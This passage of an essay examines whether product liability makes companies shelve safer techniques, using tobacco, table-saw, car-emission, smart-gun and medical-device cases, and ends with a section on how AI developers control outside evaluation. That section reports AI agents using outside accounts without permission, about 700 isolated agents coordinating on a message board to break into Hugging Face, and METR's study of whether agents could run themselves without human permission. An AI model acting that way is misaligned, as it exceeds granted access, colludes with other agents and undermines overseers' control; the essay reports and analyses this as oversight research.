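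A third account comes from Jones Day, a law firm that worked for Liggett's rival R.J. Reynolds in the 1980s. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber, 2005), a study of tobacco company documents, quotes a Jones Day memo saying that Liggett dropped XA because of "fear of litigation" and pressure from competitors, then used its patent to keep the invention from others. The lawyers may have been setting out what a plaintiff could argue rather than what they believed.

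None of these accounts comes from the people who made the decision, but all three give the same motive, and it fits the law of the time. Cigarette makers argued that nobody had proved that smoking caused disease and that nobody could make a safer cigarette. The American Law Institute had accepted that cigarettes were not defective merely because they were dangerous. Givelber points out that a company cannot be at fault for failing to make a product safer if that is impossible. XA threatened this defence for every ordinary cigarette, whether already sold or still to be sold by Liggett and its rivals. Mold's testimony concerns past sales, while the rivals' reported fear is closer to the rising-standard effect, since they would have had to match a safe cigarette on the market or defend their existing ones.

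Courts did not raise the standard much. *Judge Allows Tobacco Firms' Trial to Continue*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the judge at the 1988 trial over Rose Cipollone's death dismissed the claim that Liggett and two other companies had caused her lung cancer by not marketing a safer cigarette. He let the jury consider whether the companies had conspired to hide the dangers of smoking. A law review note, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, explains that the safer-cigarette claim failed on causation. In *Rose v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (New York Courts), an appeal court later threw out a verdict for another smoker because she had no evidence that smokers would accept the low-tar, low-nicotine cigarettes she proposed as the safer design.

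That ruling may make the lawyers' fears look exaggerated, but it also suggests why a company would keep a safer cigarette off the market. If a plaintiff has to show that smokers would accept the safer design, the best evidence is a safer cigarette that sells well, and XA might have provided that evidence.

The strongest evidence against the view that firms generally suppress safer techniques comes from the federal government's case against the tobacco industry. The Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that in July 2004 Judge Gladys Kessler let the government go to trial on its claim that the companies had suppressed less hazardous cigarettes. Her 2006 decision went against the companies on most points, and she found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she also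 found that the government had not proved that they deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes. Because that finding covers a group of companies, it does not settle what happened at Liggett, but it is evidence against treating XA as typical.

Liggett also had reasons unrelated to lawsuits for holding back XA. Selling one brand as safer would have implied that its others were harmful, and some smokers might have quit. As in the Gilead litigation, protecting an existing product's sales could explain the decision without any fear of liability. Health claims might also have led the Food and Drug Administration to regulate cigarettes as drugs. And XA may not have helped people. Smokers of low-tar cigarettes inhale more deeply and lose any benefit the lower tar might have brought, and animal tests would not reveal this effect. Givelber guesses that tort law benefited public health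 by helping to hold back "safe" cigarettes, because they might have persuaded people to keep smoking.

R.J. Reynolds developed a safer cigarette, Premier, despite the legal risk. Premier heated tobacco instead of burning it. The company's lawyers prepared arguments for why it was not at fault for failing to develop Premier sooner. They concluded that the evidence rule on later safety improvements would give the company almost no protection, because the rule has an exception for proving feasibility. The American Medical Association then led a campaign to have Premier regulated as a drug, so some of the resistance to safer cigarettes came from doctors.

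The most direct evidence about the suppression of research, as opposed to finished products, comes from Philip Morris. The tobacco companies reportedly had a "gentleman's agreement" not to do biological research in their own laboratories, though Givelber says they often broke a similar understanding about safer cigarettes. Helmut Wakeham, a senior researcher at Philip Morris, wrote that the industry's scientists had not been allowed to contribute to work on the problem of smoking and health "because of the liability suit situation". He wrote this years before lawyers questioned him about it in a lawsuit, so he was not shaping it for that case. Much of the research he had in mind was probably hazard research, which a company may avoid for the reasons Wagner gives, but the same work could have guided the design of a less harmful cigarette.

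### The SawStop brake

Stephen Gass developed the SawStop table-saw brake in 1999, outside the established manufacturers. The saw detects when its blade touches flesh, stops the blade at once and pulls it down into the body of the saw. Gass presented the device to several large manufacturers, including Ryobi in 2000. They could decide whether to use it, but they could not stop him from inventing it or telling courts about it.

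*Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (Torruella, 2011) describes a lawsuit against one of them that did not. In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, was cutting wood on a Ryobi saw that his employer had bought for $179 when his left hand slipped into the blade. He sued Ryobi, and Gass testified for him as an expert witness. The jury awarded $1.5 million. It found Osorio 35 percent at fault, but this did not reduce the award because the jury also found Ryobi liable for breach of warranty, which in Massachusetts works much like strict product liability.

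Ryobi appealed, arguing that Osorio had not offered a realistic alternative to a cheap, light saw. Gass had put the added cost at less than $150, which could still have nearly doubled the price. A saw with the brake would probably have been larger and heavier. Gass conceded that the brake could go off without anyone touching the blade, particularly in wet or pressure-treated wood. The two sides disagreed about whether a small saw could absorb the force of stopping the blade. The appeal court upheld the verdict. Under Massachusetts law, it was up to the jury to balance cost and weight against the danger, and Osorio did not have to prove that the brake was worth its cost. It also did not matter that no major manufacturer used the brake.

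Under the Hand formula, a $150 brake is worth its cost if it prevents at least $150 of expected injury over the life of the saw. Preventing one injury as costly as Osorio's for every 10,000 saws would be enough. If a manufacturer expected far fewer or far milder injuries, the brake would fail the test even if it worked perfectly.

Osorio alleged that the manufacturers shared an understanding that if one adopted SawStop, the rest would face greater liability for not doing so. SawStop made a similar allegation in an antitrust suit against nearly two dozen saw companies and their affiliates. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, SawStop said that at least eight manufacturers held a separate session at a trade association meeting in October 2001 and agreed to boycott its technology. By SawStop's own account, some companies had worried about the brake's cost and reliability, while others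 had worried that if only some manufacturers adopted it, the rest might be liable for selling an unsafe product.

A trial judge dismissed SawStop's suit for lack of facts showing an agreement among the manufacturers. On appeal, *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc* (Agee, 2015) allowed the boycott claim to continue. In 2018 the same appeals court ended the case because SawStop had sued too late (Justia, *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2018). No court decided whether the manufacturers had made such an agreement.

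The alleged fear of lawsuits over saws without the brake cannot easily explain why one manufacturer, acting alone, would turn the brake down. If adopting it exposed rivals to lawsuits, the first company to adopt it would gain an advantage over them. The fear makes more sense for a company that planned to put the brake only on its expensive saws, or for manufacturers that had agreed to hold back together. Without proof of an agreement, cost, licence fees and doubts about reliability are enough to explain why each manufacturer refused. The Osorio jury also heard that Ryobi was developing its own flesh-detection technology in a joint venture with competitors. This suggests that the companies did not want to prevent such devices from being developed, although a joint venture can also help rivals agree on how fast to move.

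The brake reached the market because SawStop began making its own saws. In 2017, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed a rule that would in effect require such a device on table saws, and it issued a revised proposal in 2023. The rule would prevent rivals from undercutting a manufacturer by leaving out the brake, but it could also make all manufacturers dependent on SawStop's patents.

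The verdict against Ryobi is better evidence for the rising-standard effect than the alleged boycott is. After an inventor showed that a brake could make saws safer, a jury held Ryobi liable for selling a saw without one. Refusing to take a licence did not protect Ryobi, because courts could learn about the brake from its inventor.

### Agreements among car makers

An agreement among rivals can prevent anyone from showing how much safer an industry's products could be. The US Justice Department alleged such an agreement in 1969, when it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over smog. The government had encouraged car makers to cooperate on pollution controls, but Time magazine reported that the department now accused them of cooperating to impede the controls, "hindering and delaying" new devices as far back as 1953. The court's opinion on the settlement,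 reproduced by vLex, describes an alleged conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents on it from others.

The parties settled after eight months of negotiation, and the case never went to trial. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which revised the settlement, also rested on consent and contained no findings of fact. Suits by 22 states and others over the same alleged conspiracy were dismissed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict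 Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

Tort liability was probably not the car makers' main concern, because someone with lungs damaged by smog could hardly trace the harm to one company's cars. Regulators were the greater threat. If a regulator requires whatever the best company can achieve, companies gain by making sure none of them gets far ahead. This is the rising-standard effect with a regulator in place of a court, and the terms of the settlement seem designed to prevent it. But nobody proved that the car makers acted for this reason, or that they delayed a device that was ready to use.

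The evidence is much stronger in a European case about diesel cars. Selective catalytic reduction removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust gas using a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, which the car carries in a separate tank. A larger tank lets the car clean more of its exhaust before the driver has to refill it. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), five German car makers broke competition law between June 2009 and October 2014 in how they developed these systems. DieselNet, a technical news service, reports that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. The Commission said this removed uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust beyond what the law required, which it called "over-fulfilment".

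The Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen companies €875 million, the law firm Kramer Levin reports. They settled in return for lower fines, and Daimler paid nothing because it had disclosed the cartel. The EU had never before banned a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without price fixing or division of markets.

These companies sold cars that used the technique, so they did not suppress the technique itself, but they agreed not to compete over how well it worked. According to the OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations* (2021), Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the companies had the technology to cut emissions further than the law required.

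The agreement is what one would expect when other people bear the residual harm. A larger tank costs money and takes up space, while cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people who did not buy the car. Even a company that did not care whether the legal limit later became stricter would have had little reason to go beyond it. Some companies may have worried that cleaner cars would lead regulators to expect more, but saving space and money is enough to explain the agreement. The case shows that companies can jointly hold a safer technique to the legal minimum, but it is weak evidence that they did so because they feared a higher standard.

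### New Jersey's smart-gun law

In 2002 New Jersey's legislature passed a law that would have raised the legal standard automatically. A smart gun, which the statute calls a personalized handgun, is designed to fire only for an authorised user. According to the New Jersey Legislature's *Statement to Senate, No. 101* (2019), the law would have barred manufacturers and dealers from selling other handguns in the state once smart guns had been available in shops for three years. Availability anywhere in the country counted, according to CBS News.

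The sponsors had hoped to encourage the technology, and the mandate offered inventors a large reward. Whoever sold the first acceptable smart gun could expect every handgun buyer in New Jersey to need one a few years later. That first sale would threaten companies that sold ordinary handguns and customers who preferred them. They could not control an outside inventor's research, but the inventor would still need manufacturers, dealers and buyers, and opponents of the mandate could put pressure on all three.

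CBS News reports that the governor, Phil Murphy, later said the law had allowed enormous pressure on gun manufacturers not to pursue the necessary research. He and the sponsors said that gun-rights supporters had opposed smart guns because the sale of one would amount to a handgun ban in New Jersey. In a statement published by the New Jersey Assembly Democrats, Gordon Johnson, one of the sponsors, admitted that the law had in effect restricted access to smart guns. These statements carry some weight because they come from supporters of the technology explaining why their own side's law had failed, although they were also trying to pass a new one.

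*Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a guide from the gun-control group Giffords, says the old mandate was law from 2003 to 2019 but never took effect because no suitable product was commercially available. *N.J. Governor Signs Law to Require Firearm Retailers to Sell "Smart Guns"*, an article in America's 1st Freedom, a magazine of the National Rifle Association, which opposed the mandate, argues that nobody had yet made a reliable smart gun. Buyers who rely on a gun for self-defence have good reason to worry about electronics that may fail, so smart guns might have sold badly in New Jersey without any mandate.

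The legislature repealed the three-year trigger in 2019. The new law created a commission to set performance standards and keep a list of approved smart guns. Licensed dealers must, with limited exceptions, offer at least one approved model, but they can keep selling ordinary handguns. The first sale of a smart gun therefore no longer leads to a ban on other handguns. If smart guns became common after the repeal, that would fit the sponsors' account, but better electronics could also explain it.

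New Jersey's smart-gun law matches the theory most closely in form, since it tied a discovery to a new legal duty. Officials from the side that passed the law said this link backfired. But the duty came from a statute rather than a negligence rule, and most of the reported resistance came from people who wanted to keep buying ordinary guns. A court applying the Hand formula would weigh a smart gun's cost and reliability before requiring one, so a single early product would not by itself lead to a ban on ordinary guns.

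### The cases nobody sees

Each of these cases became public for a reason that would not apply to every company. Liggett's project came out because smokers and a state sued the industry. The European Commission learned of the diesel agreement from Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting it. Gass could talk about his brake because he did not work for a saw manufacturer. A company that developed a safer technique on its own and faced no lawsuit could have shelved it without outsiders finding out.

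Lawsuits also bring out the most damaging documents. A plaintiff's lawyer who reads thousands of memos will show the jury the one about fear of litigation, not the many about production costs. Few people sue a company for promptly adopting a safer technique, so companies that did so rarely appear in the record.

These two distortions work in opposite directions, and a count of known cases cannot show which is larger. Suppose companies shelve 1,000 safer techniques, 100 because they fear liability and 900 because of cost or poor performance. If memos about lawsuits attract plaintiffs, 10 percent of the liability cases might come to light but only 1 percent of the others. The public would then know of 10 liability cases and 9 others, and might conclude that liability explains about half of all shelved techniques instead of a tenth. But if companies that fear liability are careful about what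 they write down, perhaps only 1 percent of their cases would come to light, compared with 5 percent of the others. The public would then know of one liability case and 45 others, and might conclude that liability hardly matters.

Research that never begins is even harder to detect. Liggett had worked on XA for two decades and bought the palladium before it abandoned the project. If its lawyers had foreseen the legal risk at the start, there might have been no product, patent or stockpile to discover. The known cases of shelved techniques therefore come disproportionately from companies that did not expect the legal risk or at first thought it was worth taking.

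Givelber quotes an essay on automotive engineering that describes a less dramatic form of this behaviour. It says car makers hesitate to improve designs quickly because plaintiffs may use the changes as evidence that earlier designs were defective. Delaying an ordinary improvement by a year or two would seldom produce a lawsuit or a revealing memo, but many such delays could do more harm than abandoning one safer cigarette. Givelber concedes that direct evidence of these effects is hard to find. He also quotes Steven Garber, who studied how liability affects business decisions and observed that many of its most important effects cannot be seen or measured. Garber meant both the dangerous conduct that liability prevents and the innovation it discourages.

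Tobacco is also hard to generalise from. Most companies can replace a dangerous product with a safer one and settle the old claims, as Givelber points out, but cigarette makers had no safe product to switch to and could blame smokers for ignoring the warnings. To estimate how often liability holds back a safer technique, a researcher would need a list of techniques or companies chosen without regard to whether they ended up in court.

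## What do the statistics show about liability and safety innovation?

Economists' studies of large samples of companies, products and patents mostly contradict business scholar Michael Porter's 1990 claim that American product liability was so extreme and uncertain that it held back innovation. Several suggest that liability encourages safety research. But these studies measure what happens when companies face more or less liability, not the rising-standard effect.

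### A model of higher and lower liability

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, explain with a simple model why liability might encourage some research and discourage the rest. A company sells a product that earns a certain profit and has some probability of injuring someone. If it does, the company expects to lose an amount H, which includes legal costs, staff time and damage to its reputation. The company can try to develop a replacement. Its research effort is the probability that it succeeds, and the research costs half the square of that probability. The company increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it is worth, which gives:

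effort = gain in profit + (fall in accident probability × H)

Suppose a safer replacement would add 0.05 to profit and cut the accident probability from 0.3 to 0.1. Effort is 0.15 when H is 0.5 and rises to 0.25 when H doubles to 1. Now suppose a riskier replacement would add 0.2 to profit but raise the accident probability from 0.3 to 0.4. Effort is again 0.15 when H is 0.5, but it falls to 0.10 when H doubles. Higher liability therefore shifts research towards safer products, and its effect on total research effort depends on which kinds of product the firm could develop.

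In this model, the company pays in proportion to the injuries its product causes, much as under strict liability, and a discovery never changes what courts require. Under negligence, a company that took due care would have an H close to zero. The formula would also have to subtract the cost of the extra precautions that courts would demand after the discovery. If those precautions cost 0.2, the company would lose 0.15 on the safer replacement and would do no research. A study that finds more research where H is higher supports the formula, but it does not show that the cost of extra precautions is zero.

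### Research budgets in manufacturing

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published the first large study in 1993. They compared the liability insurance costs of large US manufacturers in the 1980s with how much the companies invested in research and development (R&D). They estimated that liability raised R&D intensity by 15 percent at the average level of liability costs. The relationship was positive when liability costs were low or moderate and turned negative only when they were very high.

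The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which Galasso and Luo take as a sign that companies were redesigning products to make them safer. This difference is also mild evidence that companies were not choosing research they could hide from courts, since processes are easier to keep secret. But lawsuits often concern product designs, which would draw research towards products anyway.

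In a 2012 review, Viscusi was less encouraged by these results than Galasso and Luo are. He wrote that cause and effect were hard to separate, and reported that industries with rapid technological change or many patents had high liability costs relative to sales. He attributed this to courts' dislike of novel technology. Whatever the reason, research may lead to liability costs as well as result from them. The study also measured all R&D, and a company might respond to expensive insurance by developing a product that is more profitable but no safer.

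Viscusi also cited work by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd on state laws that reduced liability. Some of these reforms, including caps on damages for pain and suffering, were associated with fewer accidental deaths, not counting road accidents. On balance, the reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths between 1981 and 2000. If that estimate is right, lower liability can make people safer, but deaths can fall for reasons other than research, such as cheaper medical care or wider use of existing safety products.

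### Caps on malpractice damages

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) uses changes in state law to get closer to a causal estimate. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced or removed caps on damages for pain and suffering and other non-economic losses. The caps reduced what doctors could expect to pay for malpractice. While a cap was in force, inventors in the state applied for about 14 percent fewer medical device patents, which Galasso and Luo later gave as 15 percent. The median state without a cap had 28 such patents a year, so the drop amounts to about four.

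The decline was largest in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, where patients often sue, and small in dentistry and optics. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not decline, so a general slump in invention is an unlikely explanation. The lost patents were mostly of middling quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them, and the caps did not reduce the number in the highest or lowest fifth.

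Galasso and Luo's explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make a bad outcome less likely, such as monitoring equipment. Even a careful doctor gains from having fewer injured patients, since the average doctor in one large sample spent more than four years of a forty-year career with an unresolved claim. Malpractice law therefore creates some of the incentives of strict liability, although it is a form of negligence law and in theory gives a doctor who takes due care no such reason to buy these devices.

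The result is weaker evidence about companies that control their own research, because most device makers, like the maker of spark catchers, gain from other people's liability without bearing it. But a sizeable part of the decline came from doctors who were also inventors. They faced malpractice claims and still invented more when liability was higher, though a doctor with a device to sell can earn money from a stricter standard.

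### Implant suppliers and radiation overdoses

Liability reduced innovation sharply in one part of the same industry. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after its products failed. Its patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the material and earned only a few thousand dollars from these implants. DuPont won every case, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost more than $40 million. The company stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, a Brookings article by Galasso and Luo, cites a survey in which about 60 percent of polymer suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason.

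Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compare patents on implants, whose suppliers had become more exposed to lawsuits, with patents on other medical devices, whose suppliers had not. Implant patenting fell about 35 percent relative to patenting of the other devices. Patenting of polymers, the suppliers' own technology, did not change significantly.

The suppliers were leaving a market that earned them very little, and nothing suggests they were trying to avoid discovering safer materials. Some of the lost implants might have been safer than those already on sale, so liability can hold back safety research even when nobody fears a higher standard of care. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants.

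Companies may also do more safety research when the law has not changed. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans, which combine X-rays taken from many angles. The hospital had set up the scanner wrongly, and courts cleared the manufacturers. The New York Times published more than 20 articles on such accidents over the next two years.

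Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compare patents on radiation safety with patents on other features of the same kinds of device from 2005 to 2015. After the accidents, each category of safety patent gained about 1.8 applications a year relative to the other categories, roughly 110 percent more than it would otherwise have had. Companies moving researchers from other features to safety could explain some of that difference. Most comparisons with other kinds of medical device give increases of 56 to 87 percent.

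CT manufacturers also revived a technique for constructing images that the entire industry had set aside for years. It could cut the radiation dose by as much as 80 to 90 percent in some uses, but it was slow and produced images unlike those that radiologists had learned to read. Before the accidents, doctors had wanted speed and image quality. Manufacturers had set the technique aside for reasons that had little to do with liability, and they took it up once customers cared more about radiation. This complicates studies of lawsuits, because a wave of lawsuits brings publicity that may make customers more willing to pay for safety.

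### Lawsuits against device makers

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studies companies that were themselves sued. It follows 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass litigation, with more than 215,000 cases in total. While a company was defending lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of that type. Its competitors also slowed down, but by less. Applications for other types of device did not fall.

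The companies' patenting in the affected fields did not decline, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety, judging by words such as "safe", "error" and "failure" in titles and abstracts. A smaller share of the problems reported for devices introduced during and after the litigation involved injury or death. Without data on how many patients used each device, this does not prove that the devices were safer.

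Of the findings in these studies, the delay in launching products comes closest to the behaviour that the liability argument predicts. Litigation lasted about seven years on average. New applications fell soon after it began and recovered only when it ended, whether the case was short or long. If companies had simply needed time to develop safer devices, applications should have recovered before the longer cases ended. Galasso and Luo suggest that companies feared plaintiffs would use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective, and industry insiders told them the same. This is the problem Posner described to Ford, and it would explain why companies patented safety features but waited to sell them. Uncertainty about what courts and regulators would require could also have made companies wait.

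In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over the design of medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, and lawsuits over those devices became less common. The remaining lawsuits had an estimated effect on new products of close to zero, perhaps because they were more often about manufacturing faults, which a new design does not help plaintiffs prove. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

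The same study provides evidence on whether companies gain by keeping hazards hidden from the public. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report many malfunctions and injuries in summaries that it did not publish. These summaries covered 5.8 million incidents. Companies with more published reports were more likely to face litigation, but additional unpublished reports made no difference. A hazard that only the company and its regulator know about therefore seems to produce few lawsuits. There is little sign that companies used the summaries to hide their worst results. The unpublished reports did not increase with the number of deaths and serious injuries, partly because FDA rules kept deaths and some injuries out of the summaries.

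### What averages and patents can hide

Together, these studies are good evidence against the idea that companies facing liability generally avoid safety research. They don't rule out the narrower argument that a company avoids only discoveries that would cost it more in required precautions than they saved, because an average can rise even as such projects disappear.

Suppose companies in an industry have 100 safety projects. Higher liability leads them to start 20 more, each of which prevents $2 million of harm. It also leads them to drop 10 that would each have prevented $10 million of harm but would have obliged them to buy expensive precautions. The number of projects rises by 10 percent, so a researcher counting patents would report that liability had encouraged safety, even though the projects now prevent $60 million less harm.

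The patent count would be still more misleading if companies avoided patents to keep some of their discoveries from the courts. Galasso and Luo acknowledge that companies don't patent every invention, but cite evidence that they are more likely to patent the valuable ones. That may not hold for a technique that would help victims but cost its owner money. Hazard research is even harder to count this way, since a company usually can't patent a finding that a product causes cancer.

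None of the Galasso and Luo studies compares negligence with strict liability either. The caps changed how much doctors might pay, the Vitek litigation changed whom patients sued, and *Riegel* removed many claims. *The impact of changing liability standards on new product introduction* comes closer, since it tests the effect of a change in the legal standard that increased producers' liability. It finds that R&D spending and new product introductions fell, which conflicts with Viscusi and Moore's result for moderate liability costs. This finding may not count against strict liability, because the data describe whole industries and combine all new products, so the decline could consist largely of risky products that companies decided not to sell.

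Most of this research studies medical devices, where the effect would also be harder to find. The FDA requires evidence of safety before a high-risk device goes on sale, and doctors and competitors do their own research, so a single manufacturer has limited control over what courts can find out. The argument would apply more strongly in an industry where the company facing liability has most of the relevant knowledge.

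### A study that could test the argument

A better test would start with research proposals instead of patents. Researchers would need companies' internal lists of proposed safety projects, including rejected ones, from before and after a change from negligence to strict liability. Engineers who did not know which projects had gone ahead would separate those likely to increase what a careful company had to spend on precautions from those likely to reduce it. If the rising-standard effect exists, the change to strict liability should make projects more likely to go ahead in the first group than in the second, relative to before the change.

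Suppose that after the change, companies fund 45 percent of the proposals in the first group, up from 30 percent, and 55 percent of those in the second, up from 50 percent. The funded share has risen by 10 percentage points more in the first group than in the second. If both groups gained equally at similar companies whose liability rule did not change, those 10 points would be an estimate of the rising-standard effect. If both groups instead gained equally at the companies whose rule did change, that would suggest that strict liability increased safety research for some other reason.

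A suitable change in the law would be hard to find. State malpractice caps suited Galasso and Luo's study because most doctors practise in one state, but a manufacturer that sells nationwide would be unlikely to change its research because of one state's rule. A national change that applied to some products and not others, as *Riegel* did, would be more useful. Companies would also have to open their records, which those with the most to hide would be least willing to do. A government agency could collect the records from every company in an industry and guarantee that plaintiffs would not see them.

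Even complete records would omit projects that scientists never proposed because they expected the legal department to object. To study some of these decisions experimentally, researchers could give R&D managers and company lawyers the same list of possible safety projects, tell a random half of the participants that negligence applies and the rest that strict liability does, and ask which projects they would fund. People may answer differently when no real money is at stake, but the experiment would record decisions not to begin research, which don't appear in patents or product applications.

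## Who controls research on the risks of AI systems?

The developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, hold more of the evidence about their products than medical device makers do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the developers have: records of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods that shape a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. How much control this gives them over research depends on who else can examine the models and on what terms.

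### Who evaluates frontier models

Developers study the hazards of their own models by evaluating what the models can do and how they behave. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues write in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that verifying safety falls largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire to test the finished product.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced systems, is less closely tied to the companies. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it takes no money from AI companies, although they let it use their models extensively for free. It still needs their permission to see anything that isn't public.

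Governments test models too. According to a letter to OpenAI released by the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August 2026 that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had twice interacted with real outside accounts and services without permission during its cybersecurity tests. The agents were running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The letter also cites a separate incident that Irregular, an evaluator working for OpenAI, identified.

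In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot that lets outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, but thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and points out that nobody forced it to choose any.

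### What evaluators may see and publish

The company decides whether to give an evaluator access, and the two then negotiate the terms. METR has described its terms in unusual detail.

From February to March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could set themselves running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to stop. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies could remove non-public information about themselves from the public report, but they had no right to approve it. Some earlier agreements had given companies that right.

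Each company could also leave quietly at any point before it approved the release of its information. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies and not known about the fifth. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a company could use this option to withhold the findings that would hurt it most. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

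METR's next large investigation was of an actual accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

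OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to its own systems, and its plans for preventing a repeat. It could remove non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it about $400,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI also gave METR more access than the two days on site it had first offered. When METR, in its drafts, raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a fuller set of transcripts. METR reported that, apart from the removals disclosed in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

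According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation of such an incident would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data to find out whether the models had behaved this way before. OpenAI had excluded the earlier training incidents from METR's scope, and those incidents would show what the company could have known beforehand.

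Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set different limits when METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

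That reason is plausible and has nothing to do with lawsuits. But a company could use the same power to remove evidence that a plaintiff would want. METR's main protection is its right to tell readers when a conclusion depends on something the company removed, though readers still cannot check the missing evidence.

### What companies study in their published papers

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an AI model, the researchers classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that arise once people are using a system, such as misinformation or errors in medical settings.

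Only 4 percent of all 1,527 generative AI papers from the companies dealt with these risks, compared with 6 percent of all 3,578 from the universities. The table shows the numbers for five of the eight topics, after splitting credit for each paper among the institutions that wrote it.

| Topic | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
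| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |

None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots, although people were already suing the chatbot company Character.AI over self-harm among teenagers.

Strauss and colleagues call companies' secrecy about data on deployed systems an economically rational response to litigation risk and competition. Their counts do not test that explanation, and the table's figures on factual errors fit it poorly. Such errors have already created legal trouble, yet companies devote twice as large a share of their papers to them as universities do. Customers notice these errors, so a developer gains from fixing them whatever the courts do. Misinformation often harms people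 who are not the developer's customers, and companies lag universities in research on it. That looks more like Posner's bystander problem than fear of a rising standard of care, though it doesn't explain the gap in medicine, where customers are often the ones at risk.

Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability as a whole, 16 percent compared with 12 percent. Much of this work is on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) and on testing before release.

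The researchers left out system cards, the documents in which developers publish test results for a new model, although a company would most naturally report hazard research there. The sample also ends in March 2025. Most importantly, a count of papers cannot distinguish research that a company never did from research that it did and kept to itself. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons.

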